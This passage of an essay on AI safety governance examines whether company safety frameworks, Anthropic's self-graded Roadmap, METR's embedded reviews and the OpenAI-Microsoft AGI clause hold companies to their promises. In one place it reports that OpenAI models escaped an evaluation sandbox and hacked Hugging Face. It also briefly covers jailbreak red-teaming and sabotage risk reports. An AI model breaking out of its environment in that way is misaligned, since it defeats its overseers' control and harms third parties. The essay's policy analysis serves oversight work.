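Two months later, in July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during an internal evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In the Iowa Attorney General's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), attorneys general from several states wrote that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its supposedly isolated environment was isolated. These were later models, so the incident doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex needed the missing safeguards, but the risk column describes this kind of model, one that can break out of a sandbox.

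That month OpenAI also reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that its tests had missed new kinds of failure in a model trained for long tasks. Its staff discovered these failures while using the model, and OpenAI paused their access. This is a further reason to doubt that a few proxies could have settled the question of autonomy in February.

By August 18, OpenAI required monitoring whenever its more capable models used tools during evaluations or reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. The requirement depends on the model's capability, not on a separate finding about autonomy. In February, OpenAI had promised to make what it meant "more explicit in future versions" of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described changes to the framework as something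 the company would do.

According to the same post, OpenAI determined on August 7 that a coming model, Astra, might have reached Critical, the framework's highest level for cybersecurity. At that level, the framework tells OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused many projects and put its largest planned training run on hold, but continued some Astra training under stricter security. OpenAI did not say whether that security met the Critical standard, so it is unclear whether the framework's wording allowed the training to continue. OpenAI could argue that its evidence was preliminary, but in February it had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High on similar grounds.

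### The incentive to promise less

Suppose two companies let their staff use a model with strong hacking skills and check its activity only afterward. One had promised safeguards against misalignment before any such use, and the other had promised "appropriate" precautions. The attorney general could prove the first company's violation largely from that company's own documents, but would need experts to argue about what was appropriate for the second. Both companies behaved the same way, but the one that made the clearer promise is more likely to be fined.

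The same incentive discourages candor. The critics relied heavily on OpenAI's admissions that it had no good test for autonomy and that its monitoring fell short. SB 53 requires companies to publish summaries of their risk assessments, but a more guarded company could have published one without either admission.

The Frontier Governance Framework is what one would expect from a company responding to this incentive, but there are other explanations. The Preparedness Framework deals with much larger disasters than SB 53 does, so it might have covered too little on its own. OpenAI also needed a document that would satisfy European regulators. The dispute can't be the only reason for separating legal compliance from voluntary commitments, because Anthropic, according to TensorFeed, had already published a separate compliance framework in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary.

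A separate document may protect a company less than it seems to. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for dealing with catastrophic risks, and the Preparedness Framework appears to fit that definition whatever OpenAI calls it. A company that falsely claimed to follow its voluntary policy might also violate the law's ban on misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

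Vague wording is risky for the company too. A judge deciding what "appropriate" means could look at what other companies do and set a higher standard than the company had in mind. SB 53 requires courts to interpret it "liberally" to achieve its purposes. In contract disputes, courts often resolve an ambiguity against whoever wrote the text, though it is unclear whether a court would do the same with a safety framework.

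The fines are also small. The maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company to which the law fully applies. A company might care more about headlines saying it broke the law, but the fine alone gives it little reason to rewrite a safety policy or obey one. Companies can also change their frameworks whenever they like, so they can make a specific promise and withdraw it when it becomes inconvenient. This makes specific promises less risky for companies to make, but also less valuable to everyone else.

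### Rules that companies don't write

Legislators could reduce the incentive by setting some requirements themselves. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, regardless of the company's own policy. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, writing that regulation "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025 as part of the RAISE Act, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. As a result, New York will also rely mainly on companies' own frameworks.

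The approach may spread further. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposes a national framework based on state laws. They include SB 53, the RAISE Act and a bill in Illinois, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

The European code requires somewhat more, judging by what OpenAI wrote to comply with it. OpenAI must decide every six months whether to update its risk report on its most capable models, and must draw up a plan to correct any failure to follow the code. Its framework also covers harmful manipulation, such as election interference, which SB 53 does not count as a catastrophic risk. But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and sets no levels for it.

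In August OpenAI asked California for stricter rules, although it had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. It wanted the law to require companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to strengthen security throughout development. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warned that such rules could become a "moat" that protects OpenAI from smaller competitors, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. That risk would be greater if California extended the rules to companies below the $500 million revenue threshold. But a common rule would prevent any of the largest companies from lowering its legal risk by promising less monitoring than the others.

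California could also keep its present approach and add one requirement. For every capability threshold, companies would have to state in their frameworks which test they will use, which safeguards they will apply, and what they will do if the test is missing or inconclusive. Companies would still choose their own thresholds, so legislators would not have to predict the technology. Some companies might set thresholds that no model is likely to reach soon, but outsiders could see that and criticize them. Under this requirement, OpenAI would have had to decide before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex what to do about a model whose autonomy it could not measure.

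## Who judges whether a promise was kept

California's attorney general can enforce SB 53, but most safety promises have no outside judge. The company that made the promise also decides whether the promise was kept. In January 2027, for example, Anthropic will decide whether it has done enough to release a model it held back in November. Outside evaluators now check some of Anthropic's claims, and OpenAI once agreed to let a panel of experts settle a question in its contract with Microsoft. Forecasters can also publish odds on how a company will behave.

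### Anthropic grades its own goals

When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, it began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic calls the goals "ambitious but achievable" and says that falling short would "reflect poorly" on the company. The Roadmap sets no other penalty. Anthropic hopes public goals will act as a "forcing function" and get its departments to work together.

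One of Anthropic's first goals was to become better at attacking its own safeguards. The company pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. It gave itself until January 1, 2027 to develop an internal method at least as good at finding them as the hundreds of participants in its bounty program combined. The goal covered classifiers, the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic would write a report on whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than the participants', and it had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed.

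Anthropic finished this work on October 6, according to *Previous goals*, its archive of past goals. It had built an automated system and compared it with the bounties Anthropic ran from April to September. Across 24 pairings of eight questions with three generations of classifiers, the system beat the best human submission in 23 and tied in the other. It took a day or two, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

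This is a strong result, but Anthropic wrote the test, ran it and judged the outcome. The original goal covered chemical and biological weapons, while the comparison used only the biological weapons classifiers. Anthropic also compared only the best submissions. If people found thirty different jailbreaks and the system found a single excellent one, the system could win every pairing and still miss most of the weaknesses. Anthropic plans to publish a longer account, which may address these points.

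By October 19, Anthropic had closed seven goals.

| Goal | First target date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | April 1 | Finished March 29 |
| Choose and begin one to three ambitious security projects | April 1 | Recorded as complete on April 2 |
| List what an extremely secure workplace would need, with costs | May 15 | Postponed to September 30, then "broadly achieved" |
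| Publish proposals for policymakers | July 1 | Recorded as complete on July 8 |
| Build a prototype that traces outputs to a particular set of model weights | September 30 | Completed by that date |
| Check more systematically that Claude follows its constitution | October 1 | Reworded in July, retired on October 19 |
| Outperform the bounty program | January 1, 2027 | Completed October 6, 2026 |

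None of these goals has the status "missed", though the one about Claude's constitution comes close. The constitution is a public document that describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. Anthropic had promised to update the public version within 90 days of "relevant internal updates". In July it changed this to 90 days after it deploys a model trained on the new text, and described the change as a clarification. If Anthropic revised the text internally on January 1 and deployed a model trained on it on June 1, the public version would be due by April 1 on a natural reading of the old wording, and by August 30 under the new wording.

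Anthropic retired the whole goal 18 days after its target date. It reported that it had tested its arguments about Claude's alignment, but "not as extensively as we had intended". It had also stopped routinely checking a sample of its training data against the constitution, because the check found nothing that other reviews had missed. Anthropic volunteered both facts, and dropping a redundant check is sensible, but a forecast question on whether it would meet the goal by October 1 would probably have resolved no.

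The postponed security project is a better example of why flexibility can be useful. Ten days before the deadline, Anthropic moved the project's staff to a broader effort to fix many small weaknesses, which it thought would do more for safety. A company that cared only about its record would have finished the project on time and fixed the weaknesses later.

Outsiders can find these changes because Anthropic keeps good records. The archive gives the full text of each old version, the date Anthropic set it and an explanation of what happened. A separate log lists every change by date, including the July correction of a deadline that the May Roadmap gave as September 15 instead of September 30. The archive does not highlight altered words, though, so readers have to compare long passages themselves. The public Roadmap also leaves out some details that staff, the board and the Long-Term Benefit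 Trust can see. Anthropic's current scaling policy requires regular briefings for the trust.

Anthropic could easily improve the Roadmap by replacing "moderate confidence" and "high confidence" with percentages. People read different probabilities into such phrases, as Sherman Kent found with intelligence estimates. With percentages, anyone could check after twenty or thirty goals whether Anthropic had met about 60 percent of the goals it had given a 60 percent chance.

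Critics object to self-grading more generally. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for its models' safety, but "They decide what is a good argument." Outsiders can check firm deadlines more easily. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that Anthropic missed a deadline for Claude Mythos. According to the post, Anthropic's policy gave it 30 days after some internal deployments to publish a discussion of how the new model affected its earlier risk analysis. The post also discusses whether giving a small group of customers early access counted as a public deployment, which would have made the discussion due immediately. Google and its critics had a similar dispute over the word "release".

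### METR's terms

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, and the terms of its reviews improved considerably in the autumn of 2026. METR had explained earlier, in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that its tests for Anthropic and OpenAI were informal and that it did not yet have formal arrangements for access.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote a fairly light review, published on October 20, under the older terms, which they describe in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The two reviews that METR published on November 5 came from a much deeper investigation.

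| Term | October 20 | November 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Anthropic's internal risk report only | The internal report, other private data and about fifteen staff interviews |
| Veto over publication | Yes | METR mentions none |
| What Anthropic could remove | Any part of the review | Any non-public information |
| METR's right to disclose removals | Not stated, but it disclosed that there were none | Yes, including whether its findings depended on what was removed |
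| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative on how fast Anthropic is progressing |

For the November reviews, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time employees working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models. Brinsa adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR did not ask to try unreleased models itself.

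The October reviewers had seen far less that Anthropic would want to hide, so the older terms are not necessarily better just because readers saw all of that review and only part of the evidence behind the November ones. A veto also matters most for reviews that never appear. Suppose a company commissions ten reviews and three are damning. If it vetoes those three, the public will read seven favorable reviews and may conclude that the company is careful. If it can only redact, the public will see all ten verdicts, with parts of the evidence missing.

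The right to disclose redactions lets readers learn where information is missing, but they still cannot judge that information. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

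Outside reviewers can also get a company to correct itself. In early 2026, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of a report on the risk that Claude might sabotage its work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers Anthropic's argument and the redactions in the public version. In May, METR published two versions of its review of another Anthropic report because it expected Anthropic to revise that report. METR promised a further review if the revision contained anything else that would materially affect its opinion.

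### Evaluators inside the company

The November reviews were an early result of a larger change. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, said the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and was also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic reasons that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it lets outsiders see the information and publish their conclusions.

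Embedded evaluators can notice things that a company leaves out of its reports. They can compare what staff tell them with internal data and learn about a model before the public knows it exists. But they depend on the company for access. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially, and refusing payment helps METR stay financially independent. It helps less with the dependence on access, because an evaluator who publishes harsh findings may worry about not being invited back.

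In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators "voluntarily and unilaterally" and proposes that legislation should require them, so he seems to accept that goodwill is not enough. Anthropic has set itself a December 15 deadline to publish a proposal on how governments could support these evaluators, including who should pay and how to protect their independence. Because this is a Roadmap goal, Anthropic itself will grade whether it has been met.

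Even a fully independent evaluator needs something definite to evaluate. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditors is premature, because companies do not make standardized safety claims that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Accountants can audit a company's profits because they largely agree on what a profit is. Without similar agreement on what counts as a "very low" risk, an evaluator who has to apply that label will mostly be giving a second opinion.

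METR's role is also advisory. It could publish its doubts about the threshold for AI research, but only Anthropic could declare that it had been met. METR is an *adjudicator* only if a company agrees in advance to accept its judgment.

### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

A great deal of money depended on whether OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), so OpenAI and Microsoft had a reason to agree on who would judge. Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI in return for a share of its revenue and a license to its technology. The license did not cover AGI, which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had built it. The board could therefore have cut off Microsoft's access to a system by deciding that it met this very broad definition.

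In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately agreed the year before on a financial definition of artificial general intelligence. OpenAI would have achieved it once it had systems capable of generating the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

This makes no sense as a scientific definition, since a mediocre chatbot with billions of subscribers might meet it and a brilliant system that OpenAI gave away would not. But it makes sense in a contract, because it protected Microsoft's rights until OpenAI could repay its investors. It was also less precise than it looked. Accountants can count profits already made, but somebody has to estimate the profits a system is capable of making. If a system earned $10 billion a year, the companies could have argued about whether to count one year or ten.

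In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed who decides whether OpenAI has built artificial general intelligence. An independent panel of experts would now have to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had done so. The announcement did not specify who would sit on the panel or what definition it would use. The companies also made the panel's verdict less important. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 whatever the panel decided. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel confirmed OpenAI's claim or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed the claim.

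The companies revised the agreement again in April 2026. OpenAI's payments now continue through 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of its technical progress. Microsoft's license still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The companies had negotiated for years over a definition and who would judge whether it was met, but the terms now depend mostly on dates, which seems to leave the panel with little or nothing to decide.

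Safety promises can use only part of this solution. If a company promises to publish a report every six months, no panel is needed to judge whether the deadline has passed. But dangerous abilities do not appear on a schedule, so if a company promises to add safeguards once a model has such abilities, someone still has to judge whether it does.

The bigger difference is that Microsoft stood to lose money if OpenAI misused the clause, and it could hire lawyers. If a company breaks a voluntary safety promise, the people it endangers usually have no contract to enforce. A company could create one by depositing, say, $500 million with a third party and agreeing to forfeit it if a named panel finds that the company broke its promise. The company would then want to choose the panel and the wording carefully, as Microsoft and OpenAI did. But the parties to a contract can agree to change it, and the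 public had no say when OpenAI and Microsoft removed the panel's main task.

### Forecasting what companies will do

Forecasters can tell people how far to rely on a promise, though they cannot enforce it. If a well-informed crowd had estimated that Anthropic's pledge to pause had only a 40 percent chance of surviving until 2026, people deciding whether to work there would have had a useful warning.

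It is hard to write a good forecasting question about whether a company kept its safety promises. In one draft, forecasters suppose that by the end of 2026 at least one of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI has built a model that would reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for biological and similar weapons if tested. They then predict whether any company with such a model will go back on an important commitment in its safety framework by the end of 2027.

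The condition about the model is a problem because nobody may ever know whether it was met if the company does not run the test. The draft also treats openly weakening a commitment the same as secretly ignoring it, so a "yes" would not tell readers whether the company had been dishonest. Two separate questions would be more informative.

Promises are also hard to judge when failures stay secret. Anthropic's older policy required security that made theft of its model weights "unlikely" for most criminals. Under the draft's lenient approach, Anthropic would count as having broken this promise only if credible reports showed that its leaders thought such theft was not unlikely and then did nothing to improve security. Almost any improvement would be enough to avoid that finding. Without a leak, the question would resolve no, so forecasters would largely be predicting whether someone inside would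 talk to a journalist.

Questions based on the Roadmap are easier to settle. Forecasters could predict whether, by January 1, 2027, Anthropic will have built a system that investigates cyberattacks with little or no human help, as it plans to. The seven closed goals give them a rough starting point. Anthropic clearly met three of the seven (43 percent) by their first target date. The figure is 71 percent if the two it recorded as complete a day and a week late were really finished on time. The question would still rely on Anthropic's own verdict unless its wording named an evaluator to check.

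Few people have a reason to read safety policies closely, so these questions may also attract few forecasters, which would make the results easy to distort. If four people give an event a 10 percent chance and a fifth enters 90 percent, the average rises to 26 percent. If 99 people enter 10 percent and one enters 90, the average is only 10.8 percent. Using the median protects against one extreme forecast, but it doesn't make up for what the other four forecasters don't know.

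The people who know the most work for the companies. An engineer who has seen a model fail a safety test can predict a delay better than any outsider. On a forecasting site that doesn't use money, anonymous forecasts from employees would make the odds more accurate, though the employees might break confidentiality agreements by taking part. On a betting market, insiders would win money from everyone else, and sensible outsiders would stay away. Executives could bet on a release date and then choose it. Polymarket bars users from markets on events they can directly influence, but a ban on company staff would also remove much of the information that makes the odds useful.

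### The model that Anthropic held back

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the public release of its newest model by six weeks and limiting how its own employees could use it. The company's filters against misuse were not yet good enough for such a capable model, and it also wanted to strengthen its monitoring. Johnson quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

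The initial delay is fixed at six weeks. It ends on January 11, 2027 if counted from the announcement, or later if Anthropic counts from a planned release date that it has not made public. Outsiders can also easily tell whether the general public has access to the model. They will find it harder to check the limits on employees, but METR, SecureBio and Accenture have people inside the company who may be able to.

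Everything else depends on the phrase "not satisfied". In the statements Johnson quotes, Amodei doesn't name a test the filters must pass, a person who will decide, or a limit on any extension. Even someone who saw every test result in January would have to ask whether Anthropic was satisfied with them. The evaluators may give their opinion, but they have no vote under the announcement. Anthropic will also try waiting two weeks before it uses new models to help train later ones, but since it calls this an experiment, it can stop at any time.

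Anthropic could reasonably argue for leaving the decision open. It is still improving the filters, and a test chosen in November might miss a weakness that its staff discover in December. A published pass mark could also encourage them to train the filters for the test. Amodei would add that Anthropic has earned some trust. In a reply to the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he defended the company's record by listing decisions that had cost it money, including an earlier delay to Claude Mythos. Mowshowitz agreed that the decisions were costly but thought that other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them.

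A costly delay is good evidence that a company takes a risk seriously. It is weaker evidence that the company will wait long enough, because the cost grows every week and the same executives have to bear it. Anthropic could keep most of its flexibility while letting someone else check the decision:

> Anthropic will not offer the model to the general public before January 11, 2027. By December 18, it will give METR a confidential list of the tests that the new safeguards must pass. It may change the list if it tells METR why. Before the release, METR will publish a statement on whether the safeguards passed, whether Anthropic made any test easier, and whether METR agrees that the model is ready. Anthropic may release the model even if METR disagrees, but not until seven days after the statement appears.

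Attackers would learn nothing about the tests, and Anthropic could add new ones in December. METR would not have a veto, but it might not want one, since it would then share the blame if something went wrong. The main drawback is that December 18 leaves less than three weeks to choose the tests, so the list might be poor. Even with a poor list, METR could see whether Anthropic had lowered its standards as the release approached.

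Amodei would eventually like the government to have a larger role, and suggested that Congress could empower a federal center for AI standards to decide when companies must pause training. Until then, a forecaster could ask whether Anthropic will release the model by January 31. That question would be easy to settle, but the answer would not show whether the safeguards were ready, so Anthropic or its evaluators would have to publish the reasons for the decision.
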